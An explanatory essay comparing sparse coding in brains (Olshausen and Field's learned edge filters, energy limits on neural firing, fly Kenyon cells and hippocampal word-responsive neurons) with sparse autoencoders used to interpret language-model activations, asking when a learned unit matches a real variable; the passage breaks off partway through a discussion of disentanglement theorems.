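# What sparse coding in brains shows about whether learned features match real concepts

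## Sparse codes in brains and in artificial dictionaries

Sparse coding represents information using many units, only a few of which are active at any one time. Neuroscientists use the idea to describe the sensory areas of the brain, where most neurons are quiet at any moment, partly because firing uses energy. In recent years, researchers who study the insides of large language models have applied the same idea by training a small extra network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active units. They hope that each unit stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge.

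Some of that hope comes from research on the brain. If neurons under pressure to fire rarely ended up signalling one meaningful thing each, perhaps a penalty on activity will do the same for an artificial network. Whether the inference holds depends on what the pressure is in each case and on what it would take for a unit to match anything real.

### What it means for a neuron to represent something

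A neuron sends signals to other neurons as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so the information is in their number and timing. The usual summary is the firing rate, the number of spikes per second, which can be zero but never negative. For example, a neuron that fires ten times in half a second has a rate of 20 spikes per second.

Suppose a monkey sees several hundred pictures, and one of its neurons fires at 50 spikes per second for faces and barely at all for anything else. An experimenter will probably say that the neuron represents faces, but people differ in how much they mean by "represents". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term into three levels. On the weakest reading, a neuron represents whatever its activity statistically depends on. A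 stricter reading also requires that the information bear on the animal's goals, or come in a format that other parts of the brain could readily use. The strictest reading requires that other parts of the brain actually use the information.

The weakest reading, on which statistical dependence is enough for representation, counts too many things as representations. Smoke depends on fire, but *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives smoke as an example of something that indicates without representing. A representation can be wrong. When a frog's fly-detecting neuron fires at a black dot on a screen, for example, it misrepresents the dot as a fly. The weakest reading also doesn't settle what a cell represents. Some cells in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive visual signals, fire when a bright patch lies next to a dark patch at a particular angle. Such a cell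 might represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small element of texture, and Baker and colleagues point out that statistical dependence supports all of these at once.

### Barlow's proposal and the 1996 experiment

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the frog's eye has five classes of output cell, each responding to its own specific pattern of light in space and time. Engineers working on pattern recognition called this kind of step "feature extraction". The neurophysiologist Horace Barlow, who had worked on the same cells, admits in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that he did not believe much of the claim at first.

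By 1972 the disbelief had given way to a general theory, which Barlow set out as five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*. One is that the sensory system is organized to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. Another is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word stands for. A third is that experience and development match each neuron's preferred pattern to regularities in the input, and a fourth is that a high firing rate means high certainty that the pattern is present.

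Having few neurons active at once does not imply that each neuron means something. For example, a code could assign each photograph in a collection its own random set of five units out of a thousand. This code is extremely sparse, and a lookup table can recover every photograph from it, but no single unit means anything. So if sparse codes do tend to have meaningful units, something besides sparsity must be responsible, whether the structure of the input, the way the code rebuilds it, or some further constraint.

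Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, found a case where sparseness plus faithful reconstruction was enough to get something that looked like biology. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled a patch of an image as a weighted sum of small patterns:

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at each point of the patch, each $\phi_i$ is a pattern from a fixed stock (the dictionary), and $a_i$ is the amount of that pattern in this particular patch. The computer had to learn the patterns from scratch by making the following cost as small as possible:

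$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty. The function $S$ penalizes activity, the constant $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of $S$, including $|x|$ and $\log(1+x^2)$, and got similar results. For the same total energy, all three give a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in a few patterns than when it is spread over many. With the logarithm and $\sigma = 1$, $S$ adds up to about 1.39 for two patterns at strength 1, but only about 1.10 for a single pattern at strength 1.41, which has the same total energy.

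For each patch, the program held the patterns fixed and searched for the best amounts $a_i$. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the patterns slightly to lower the average cost. It trained on patches of 16 by 16 pixels cut from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. The dictionary's 192 patterns began as random noise and settled after about 400,000 patch presentations. By then, nearly all of them were short, oriented, edge-like stripes, each confined to one part of the patch and one range of widths.

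Simple cells in V1 have receptive fields (the arrangements of light and dark that drive them) much like the learned patterns. The measurements agree only roughly. The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, against about 2 for the cells, and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, against about 1.5. Principal components analysis, the standard way of summarising data by its directions of greatest variance, gives nothing similar on the same sort of images. Its components spread over the whole patch, and the vast majority don't resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell.

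Olshausen and Field had partial evidence that the learned patterns are the true parts of natural images. They first ran the method on artificial images built from known sparse parts, and it recovered those parts, even overlapping ones. The true parts of photographs are not known, so the results for photographs cannot be checked this way. The resemblance to V1 shows that the brain and the algorithm arrive at similar solutions, which is good evidence that they solve a similar problem. But an edge filter could still be a useful description of images without corresponding to a variable in the world. Olshausen and Field also left open whether the approach would extend to neurons at later stages of vision, where one would look for a representation of anything as complex as a word.

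In a follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) concentrated on dictionaries with more patterns than the input has dimensions. With such a dictionary, many different combinations of patterns rebuild the same input exactly, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used. Researchers who study the internals of language models have adopted this overcomplete form.

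### Superposition

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the model's activation vector. Researchers can try to interpret this vector one number at a time, as a physiologist would record one neuron at a time. This works for some of the model's neurons, called monosemantic, which each respond to a single concept. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with nothing evident in common.

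The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. This requires that features add up, at least roughly, and there is some evidence that they do. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vision network's response to a picture containing an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its responses to separate pictures of each.

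In a toy example of superposition, a model with only two neurons stores three features as directions: French text along $(1, 0)$, cooking along $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and legal language along $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The first neuron's value goes up for French and down for the other two, while the second's goes up for cooking and down for law. Neither neuron represents a feature on its own, but the direction of the vector identifies the feature as long as only one is present at a time. If all three were often present together, they would be hard to tell apart. Superposition therefore depends on features being rare, which is why sparse coding looked like the right tool for undoing it.

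The superposition hypothesis remains unproven. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since they can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Success with a sparse dictionary does not prove it either, because such methods can find readable features where there is no superposition. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) derives a distributed code of this sort as the best option when a network has too few neurons for the variables it must represent.

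### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is sparse coding with a shortcut. Olshausen and Field's program ran a fresh search for the best amounts on every patch, which is too slow for the billions of activation vectors that a language model produces. An SAE learns a single formula that guesses the amounts in one step:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

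The vector $h$ is the model's activation and has $d$ numbers. The encoder multiplies $h$ by a table of weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, with one row per latent, and adds an offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ for each latent. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero, which gives $z$, the list of $M$ latent activations. $M$ is usually several times larger than $d$. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h}$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, with one direction per latent, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset.

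Training lowers a cost with the same two parts as in 1996:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by the constant $\lambda$. Researchers want few latents to be active, but a count of active latents provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalise the sum instead. They also fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every latent activation and lengthening every column to compensate.

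A popular alternative, the top-k version, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Researchers commonly choose a $k$ between 32 and 150, according to Barez and colleagues.

We can give the earlier two-neuron model an SAE with three latents, whose encoder rows and decoder columns both equal the three feature directions. Every encoder offset is $-0.1$, the decoder offset is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The activation is $h = (-1.2, 1.6)$, which is the cooking direction at strength 2.

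| Step | French | Cooking | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ times $h$ | −1.2 | 2.0 | −0.56 |
| After adding the offset | −1.3 | 1.9 | −0.66 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

Only one latent is active, although both of the model's neurons were. The decoder multiplies the cooking direction by 1.9 and returns $(-1.14, 1.52)$, with a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.19. The latent's value is 1.9 instead of the true strength of 2 because the L1 penalty shrinks it. The top-k rule with $k = 1$ would keep the same latent, but because it has no penalty on size, training would not push the value down.

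When French and cooking both appear at strength 1, $h = (0.4, 0.8)$, and the encoder gives 0.3 for each and zero for law. These are the right latents, but their strengths are far too low because the two directions partly cancel. A full search in the style of Olshausen and Field, with the same penalty, would give about 0.88 for each. The one-step formula's error grows with the number of features that are active together.

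Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran an early test on artificial data to see whether an SAE would find the right directions if nobody set them by hand. It generated activation vectors from twice as many known features as there were dimensions, with only a few features active in each vector. It then trained a simple SAE and measured how closely the best-aligned dictionary direction matched each true feature. The SAE recovered the features almost completely, provided that the sparsity penalty fell within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. Dictionaries up to eight times too large still worked. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE rebuilt its input well but missed the true features, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence of recovery. The same method gave such different results on a small real language model that Conjecture did not claim to have found the model's features.

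Later SAEs on real models have produced many latents that people can label easily. Peng and colleagues mention early ones for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. But how easily a latent can be labelled depends partly on the people reading it. Klindt and colleagues describe a comparison in which a sparse, nonnegative recoding of word vectors raised precision on a test of human interpretability from 46% to 92%. It predicted people's behaviour and brain scans only about as well as the dense recoding did.

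### A neuron is a part, a latent is a reconstruction

Neurons and latents are both units of a sparse code, but they are very different things. A neuron is a cell in a brain, and other cells respond to its spikes whether or not anyone is recording. Researchers create latents by training an SAE on activation vectors collected from one layer of an already trained language model as it processes text. The model passes $h$ to its later layers but never receives $z$, so deleting the SAE doesn't change the model's output.

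A latent can still be informative, because its decoder column is a direction in the model's activation space and later layers may well respond to that direction. Showing that they do requires separate evidence. Barez and colleagues treat SAEs as proxy models and warn that a proxy may contain features that do not exist in the original model, since two networks can produce the same output through different internal computations.

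Another difference is that researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and a different number gives a different set of features, whereas anatomy fixes the number of neurons in an area of cortex. If anything in a language model corresponds to a biological neuron, it is one of the model's own neurons, at least in blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and so give the individual neuron a role in the computation. Comparing a brain's neurons with an SAE's latents therefore means comparing tissue with software, and also a working part with an analyst's description of one.

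None of this guarantees that a biological neuron represents anything by itself. The cells that receive its spikes also receive spikes from thousands of its neighbours, and they could be responding to a pattern across all of them.

### Three criteria for a match

Researchers can use three criteria to test whether a unit matches a real variable. A real variable here is anything that varies across inputs and that a researcher can measure without reference to the unit, such as the angle of an edge, which person is in a photograph, or the language of a text.

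**The unit is selective and invariant.** It should respond to the variable and not to other things, and keep responding when irrelevant details change. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) define these properties formally in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Let $r$ be the unit's response, $s$ the variable of interest and $n$ any other variable. $H$ is uncertainty, $I$ is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and a vertical bar means "given that we know".

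$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}\qquad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}$$

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance all run from 0 to 1. For example, in a set of pictures where a quarter show dogs, a quarter show cats and half show neither, a unit that turns on for both animals scores 0.38 for sensitivity and 0.31 for specificity as a dog detector. Its invariance to cats is zero, because once we know whether a picture shows a dog, the presence of a cat explains all the remaining variation. Someone who looked only at a few dog pictures that switched the unit on would not see that it also responds to cats.

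The scores are only as good as the list of alternatives. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a unit that responds to redness will look like a unit for ripeness, and only ripe green apples can show the difference.

**The unit reappears when learning is repeated.** If a dictionary reflects structure in the data, a second training run from a different random start should find the same units. The theoretical version of this requirement is identifiability, which means that the true variables are the only solution to the learning problem, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units. In practice, Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when the random seed changes, and that common, clear-cut features are the most stable. Researchers can't rerun a brain's development, so the closest substitute for neurons is to look for the same kind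 of cell in other individuals.

A method can pass this test and still learn the wrong features. Principal components analysis gives essentially the same components every time it is run on the same data, but those components looked nothing like cortical cells.

**The system uses the unit.** Something downstream must depend on the unit. Only an intervention shows this convincingly, because a unit can carry information about a stimulus merely by being near the cells that the system uses. The standard example is from 1990, when Daniel Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons that prefer one direction of motion in MT, a visual area of the monkey brain. The monkeys' reports of what they had seen shifted towards that direction. Pohl and colleagues count this as evidence of a causal role that no recording could provide. The equivalent test for a latent is to remove or boost its direction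 in $h$ and check that the model's output changes as the label predicts and in no other way. This criterion is harder for an SAE to meet than for a neuron, because the model never receives the latent itself.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the rest of the brain can act on that information only after much more processing. A latent might track French text perfectly even if the model's later layers don't use the latent's direction.

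Philosophers disagree about whether the world comes already divided into the right concepts, as talk of matching "real variables" may seem to assume. Some hold that there are natural kinds and that a good set of concepts follows their boundaries. Others hold that classification depends on purpose, so a cook and a botanist can classify tomatoes differently without either being mistaken. Klindt and colleagues, whose theory starts from a fixed set of true variables behind the data, concede that this assumption is somewhat controversial and liken it to belief in a Platonic reality.

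The criteria apply to one unit and one variable at a time, and the variable has to be measurable but doesn't have to be the only correct one. One dictionary might have a single latent for dogs, and a larger one a separate latent for each breed. The latents in both dictionaries could meet the criteria. Each could be selective for its own variable, reappear whenever someone retrains a dictionary of that size, and correspond to a direction that the model's output depends on.

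## How energy limits make brain activity sparse

Barlow's case for few active neurons began as an argument about efficient description. In 1969 he wrote of an "economy of impulses", the tendency of each successive stage of a sensory system to do the same job with fewer spikes. Physiologists have since added an argument based on energy use. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, a large part of it for signalling. If each spike uses enough energy, the brain must limit how many it fires, regardless of what they represent.

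### What a spike costs

During a spike, sodium ions rush into the neuron through channels in its membrane. Pumps then push the sodium back out, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three ions. When the spike reaches the ends of the axon (the neuron's output fibre), they release the chemical glutamate onto other neurons. The glutamate opens channels that let sodium into those neurons too, and their pumps must remove it. Some sodium leaks into even a silent neuron, so the neuron needs energy to maintain its resting potential, the voltage across its membrane between spikes.

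Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up the energy used for signalling in rodents. For each spike, they calculated the least sodium that could charge the membrane of a typical neuron, including four centimetres of axon. They then multiplied it by four, a factor taken from measurements on the squid giant axon, because potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, and the two partly cancel. On these assumptions, spikes use 47% of the signalling energy, the currents that glutamate sets off in the receiving cells use 34%, and resting potentials use 13%.

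Mammalian neurons turned out to waste much less energy than squid axons. In the main excitatory cells of the cortex, sodium entry is only 24% above the theoretical minimum. With this correction, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, reduced the share of energy for spikes to 21% and raised the share for receiving cells to 50%. Most of the energy a spike requires is therefore used in the cells that receive it.

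Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the 2001 figures up to the human cortex to find out how much firing its energy supply could sustain. Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses, so each spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times the rodent figure. Measurements of glucose use imply that the cortex consumes about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute. Ion pumps use about half of this, mostly to maintain resting potentials. The rest of the pumps' share, 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules per minute, is enough for 19 billion neurons to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second each, or about one every six seconds.

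Neurons working on a task fire much faster than that. Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. The energy supply can support one neuron in 312 firing at that rate at any moment, if all the others are silent.

This number is sensitive to error because it depends on a small difference between two large estimates. If the pumps use 60% of the cortex's energy, the sustainable average rises to 0.30 spikes per second, and if they use 40%, it falls to 0.02. The later correction for mammalian spikes would cut Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike by about a quarter and raise the average to about 0.22. When Lennie changed several assumptions together so that each spike used less energy, the average reached 0.94. Even then, only about one neuron in 53 could signal strongly at the same time, so the broad conclusion holds even if the estimates are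 considerably wrong.

### The most economical share of active neurons

A limit on total firing leaves open how much firing is best. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, looked for the level of activity that carries the most information per unit of energy. In the simplest version, every neuron is either silent or active, and each is active with the same probability $p$, independently of the rest. A silent neuron costs one unit of energy and an active one costs $r$ units more. The quantity to maximise is

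$$\frac{\text{information}}{\text{energy}}=\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{1+rp}$$

The top line is the information per neuron in bits. It is highest when half the neurons are active, because that allows the greatest variety of patterns. The bottom line is the average energy per neuron. Setting the slope of the ratio to zero gives a short condition for the best $p$:

$$p=(1-p)^{1+r}$$

If activity uses no extra energy ($r=0$), information per unit of energy is highest with 50% of neurons active. That share falls to 38% when $r=1$ and to 3.3% when $r=100$. At $r=100$, a code with half its neurons active would carry nearly five times as much information as the 3.3% code but use nearly twelve times the energy. With only one neuron in 1,000 active, information per unit of energy would be about a fifth of its maximum, because silent neurons still use energy to maintain their resting potentials.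 Lennie estimated that strong signalling uses more than 100 times as much energy as rest, for which Levy and Baxter's analysis gives an optimum of about 3%.

Attwell and Laughlin used a smaller example that is more informative about individual units. In it, a brain must distinguish 100 conditions, one at a time. It could give each condition its own neuron, or it could use 15 neurons and a different pair for each condition, since there are 105 possible pairs. The table gives the total energy when a silent neuron uses one unit, and extends the same arithmetic to 1,000 conditions and to activity that uses more energy.

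| Conditions | Neurons | Active at once | Energy if $r=1$ | Energy if $r=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 200 |
| 100 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 215 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 310 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 2 | 48 | 246 |

Giving each condition its own neuron uses the least energy only when activity takes a lot of energy and there are few conditions to distinguish. With 1,000 conditions, using pairs takes far less energy even at $r=100$. In a code made of pairs, no neuron stands for a single condition. Each of the 15 neurons in the smaller code takes part in about 13 conditions, and the energy calculation doesn't require those 13 to have anything in common.

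The L1 penalty used to train SAEs has no equivalent of the energy a neuron uses at rest, because a silent latent adds nothing to the penalty. The pressure that favours shared neurons in this example is therefore missing.

### Why published estimates range from 0.3% to 40%

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, used the same ratio of information to energy and concluded that 30 to 40% of neurons should be active. This is about a hundred times Lennie's figure for strongly active neurons, mainly because the estimates measure different things.

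| Source | Firing rate that counts as active | Active share | What the share means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie, whole cortex | 50 spikes per second | 0.3% | The most that the energy supply can sustain |
| Lennie, visual cortex | 50 spikes per second | 1.6 to 4% | What the rise in glucose use during visual stimulation would support |
| Levy and Baxter, with Lennie's costs | 50 spikes per second | About 3% | Most information per unit of energy |
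| Attwell and Laughlin | 4 spikes per second or more | At most 15% | Least energy for a given number of conditions |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 to 4 spikes per second | 30 to 40% | Most information per unit of energy |

A neuron that fires 50 times per second uses far more energy than one that fires four times, so the brain can sustain fewer such neurons. The level of activity that the whole cortex can sustain also differs from the level that works best within one group of neurons. By Lennie's estimate of the available energy, if 3% of the neurons in a busy region were signalling strongly, only about a tenth of the cortex could be busy at once.

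The best share also depends on how much energy a neuron uses at rest. Wang and colleagues took their energy figures per cell and per spike from the rodent budget but assigned ten glial cells, the brain's support cells, to every neuron. This raises the energy used at rest relative to the energy used by activity, giving $r$ between about 1.6 and 2.1. With one glial cell per neuron, the same figures give $r=6.4$ at four spikes per second, and the best share drops to about 20%. Lennie's figures for human cortex have slightly fewer glial cells than neurons, so the 30 to 40% estimate is hard to accept for that tissue.

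None of these figures is a count of active neurons, though researchers sometimes treat them as counts. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer et al., 2023) cites 15% as the estimated share of the brain's neurons firing at any given time, but in the original source that figure is an upper limit calculated from energy use. Counting active neurons directly is difficult because an experimenter lowering an electrode into the cortex finds active cells more easily than silent ones.

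### What happens when food is scarce

Some synapses appear to be tuned for energy efficiency. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* describes experiments in which Harris and colleagues changed how much current passed through synapses on the route from the eye to V1. Larger currents carried more information per second, but information per unit of energy was highest at the natural current.

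Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, tested what the cortex does when the body is short of energy. They restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice had lost 15% of their body weight. The mice ate their fill before each recording, so that any differences from well-fed mice would reflect the long shortage and not momentary hunger. The researchers recorded from V1 neurons while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes.

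The excitatory currents entering each neuron were 29% smaller in underfed mice than in well-fed mice, and reversing them took an estimated 29% less ATP. Yet the neurons fired just as often. Their electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike.

Saving energy this way made the neurons less precise. With the voltage so near the threshold, random fluctuations more often set off spikes when the mouse saw stripes at angles other than the one the neuron responded to most. The range of angles that drove each neuron widened by 32%. Padamsey and colleagues could still tell from the neurons' activity whether a mouse was looking at an outdoor scene or its home cage, but they had more trouble telling similar scenes apart. The underfed mice also had trouble with fine distinctions in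 a water maze where they had to tell two stripe angles apart to find the way out. They did as well as the other mice when the angles differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5.

Ten days of leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, restored normal tuning in food-restricted mice. This suggests that the loss of precision is a regulated response to low fat reserves rather than simply a shortage of fuel in the neurons. Food restriction affects female mice much less. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024) found that ATP use fell by 24% and selectivity for angle by 27% in underfed males. In underfed females they fell by 12% and 13%, and neither change was statistically significant. Leptin levels also fell much less in the females.

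The male cortex does give up precision to save energy. But it saved energy by using less on each spike, not by firing fewer spikes, and its neurons became less selective, so the shortage made each neuron stand for something less specific. A few weeks of shortage in an adult are a poor stand-in for evolution, though, which may well have favoured low firing rates over millions of years.

Noise can also make activity sparse. Bricken and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units to rebuild clean images from noisy copies, with no penalty on activity. The more noise they added, the fewer units were active for each image, and many units in networks trained on raw pixels came to respond to edges. This happens because the ReLU step lets noise through when a unit's input is near zero but blocks it when the input is well below zero. Training therefore pushes the units' inputs far below zero,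 so that only a pattern strong enough to stand out from the noise can turn a unit on. In underfed mice, by contrast, neurons were too close to their threshold to keep noise out. Since real neurons are noisy, a low firing rate alone doesn't show that energy is the cause.

### Random wiring in the fly's mushroom body

The mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that stores memories of smells, has very sparse activity, and its active units are hard to interpret. In the fruit fly, odour signals reach it through about 50 types of input channel, most of them carrying signals that originate in one type of smell receptor. These channels feed roughly 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. A typical Kenyon cell has about seven inputs, and an odour usually activates 5 to 10% of the cells.

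In *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2013), Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells back to their channels. Some channels had more connections than others, but the researchers found no rule for which channels connected to the same cell, whether they compared the channels' preferred odours, positions or developmental origins. There are about 100 million ways to choose seven channels out of 50, so a Kenyon cell in one fly will rarely have an exact counterpart in another.

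Kenyon cells stay mostly silent because a single large neuron on each side of the brain, called APL, inhibits them. APL receives signals from the Kenyon cells, so it inhibits them more strongly as more of them fire.

This inhibition helps separate similar odours, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that two odours each activate 20 of the 50 channels and share 15 of them, an overlap of 75%. Each Kenyon cell has seven randomly chosen inputs. If a cell fires only when at least five of its inputs are active, about 10% of cells respond to each odour, and 41% of the cells that respond to one also respond to the other. If weaker inhibition lets a cell fire with as few as three active inputs, 58% of cells respond to each odour and the overlap rises to 76%.

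Andrew Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, decorrelated odor coding in the mushroom body enhances learned odor discrimination*, tested this in living flies by disrupting the feedback loop. More Kenyon cells responded to each odour, and the responses to different odours became more alike. The flies could still learn to tell dissimilar odours apart, but not similar ones. Sparse activity therefore helps flies learn to distinguish similar odours, without any cell having to stand for banana or vinegar. Of the three criteria for matching a real variable, Kenyon cells do well on use, because the fly's learned behaviour depends on their pattern of activity. But most have no evident variable to be selective for, and the same cells do not reappear from one fly to the next.

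Later, more complete wiring maps show that the connections to Kenyon cells are not entirely random. In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zhihao Zheng and colleagues (2022) mapped these connections using electron microscope images of a whole fly brain. Channels that respond mainly to food odours connected to the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance, apparently because their fibres end close together and nearby cells pick up several of them. In simulations, the real wiring was worse than random wiring at separating odours in general, but not when the signals came only through the food-related channels. Some Kenyon cells are therefore biased towards food smells, and a researcher could use the map to partly predict what activates them. This bias seems to come from the layout of the fibres, not from how few cells fire.

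### Neurons that respond to one repeated word

Theories of human memory also require sparse patterns of activity that barely overlap in the hippocampus, a structure essential for remembering events. In *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus*, Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues (2022) looked for such patterns in 34 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw a long series of words, each shown twice, and judged each time whether the word was new or repeated.

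About 10% of the hippocampal neurons changed their firing according to whether a word was new or repeated, whichever word it was. The researchers found such neurons in all four brain regions they recorded from. They also compared the spread of responses to first and second showings, and found a much rarer signal tied to particular words. In the hippocampus, a few responses to repeated words were far stronger than the rest, and removing the top 0.25% of responses from both sets eliminated the difference in spread. The other three regions had no such excess of very strong responses.

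There were 186 of these strongest responses, from 112 neurons. On average, each of these neurons responded strongly to 1.66 repeated words, and each of those words drew strong responses from 1.18 neurons. Both averages were bound to be small with only 186 responses, so the contrast with first showings is better evidence than the averages. Each word was repeated only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the same neuron would have responded to a third showing.

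If these neurons represented a word's meaning, as the very selective "concept cells" in other studies seem to, they should have responded to the first showing as well as the second, because the word was the same. Urgolites and colleagues conclude that the neurons signal the episode of having seen this word a few minutes ago in this setting. Such a neuron identifies one episode without describing its content, so a researcher who knew only a word's meaning couldn't predict which neuron would respond to it.

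### What an energy limit leaves undetermined

An energy limit can explain why few units are active at once. It can also help explain why activity patterns are easy to tell apart. Two unrelated patterns that each use 3% of the units will share only about 3% of their active units, while patterns that each use half of the units will share about half. But an energy limit barely constrains which pattern goes with which input.

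If all inputs are equally common, shuffling the patterns among them would leave the number of spikes unchanged, even though the code would become as arbitrary as one that gives each photograph a random set of units. When some inputs are more common than others, saving energy favours giving the common ones the patterns with the fewest spikes, much as frequent words tend to be short, but this still doesn't determine what any one unit stands for.

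Olshausen and Field's program ruled out such shuffling because the amounts had to rebuild the original image, and a shuffled set would rebuild the wrong one. The proofs that low-energy codes can make each neuron represent a single variable also depend on similar requirements in addition to low energy.

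## When low-energy codes give each neuron one variable

An energy limit alone does not determine what each neuron represents, but it narrows the possibilities more when combined with the fact that firing rates are never negative. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that under certain conditions, the nonnegative code that uses the least energy is modular, meaning each neuron depends on at most one underlying variable.

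### Why mixing raises the baseline

Suppose two neurons must encode two independent variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position. Each variable is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a neuron that tracks $s_1$ needs a baseline of 1 and fires at a rate of $s_1+1$.

In the theory, a neuron's energy is its average squared firing rate, which equals its variance plus the square of its average rate. Each variable has a variance of 1/3. For two neurons, each aligned to one variable, the variances add up to 2/3 and the squared average rates add up to 2, so the total energy is 2.67.

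The neurons could instead follow the combinations $0.8s_1-0.6s_2$ and $0.6s_1+0.8s_2$, which together carry the same information and have the same total variance. But each combination can fall to −1.4, the first when $s_1=-1$ and $s_2=1$, and the second when both variables are −1. Each neuron therefore needs a baseline of 1.4, and energy use rises to 2/3 + 3.92 = 4.59.

In general, a neuron that gives the variables weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ needs a baseline of $|w_1|+|w_2|$, and the square of that is

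$$(|w_1|+|w_2|)^2 = w_1^2+w_2^2+2|w_1||w_2|$$

The first two terms, summed over all the neurons, are the same for every code with the same total variance. The last term is the extra energy that mixing requires, and it disappears only if one of the weights is zero. The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues extends this argument to any number of neurons and variables, as long as the variables are independent and have equal variances and equal, symmetric ranges.

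Squaring the rate is mathematically convenient, but the brain's energy use is closer to a fixed amount per spike. With a fixed amount, the aligned neurons in the example still use less energy, because their average rates add up to 2, compared with 2.8 for the mixed neurons.

### The second theorem and its correction

Brains don't receive the variables separately. The second theorem covers a network that receives only linear mixtures of them and must rebuild those mixtures exactly from its neurons' firing. The lowest-energy code is again modular, so the neurons separate the mixed variables. The theorem requires that each variable affect the data along its own direction, and that these directions be equally strong and at right angles to each other. Random mixtures come close to meeting this requirement when there are many more measurements than variables.

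The second theorem was false as first published. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and the corrected version adds two main assumptions. One fixes the total size of the output weights, which turn firing rates back into data. The original only required that size to be finite, which would let a network keep halving its activity and doubling its weights without reaching a lowest-energy code.

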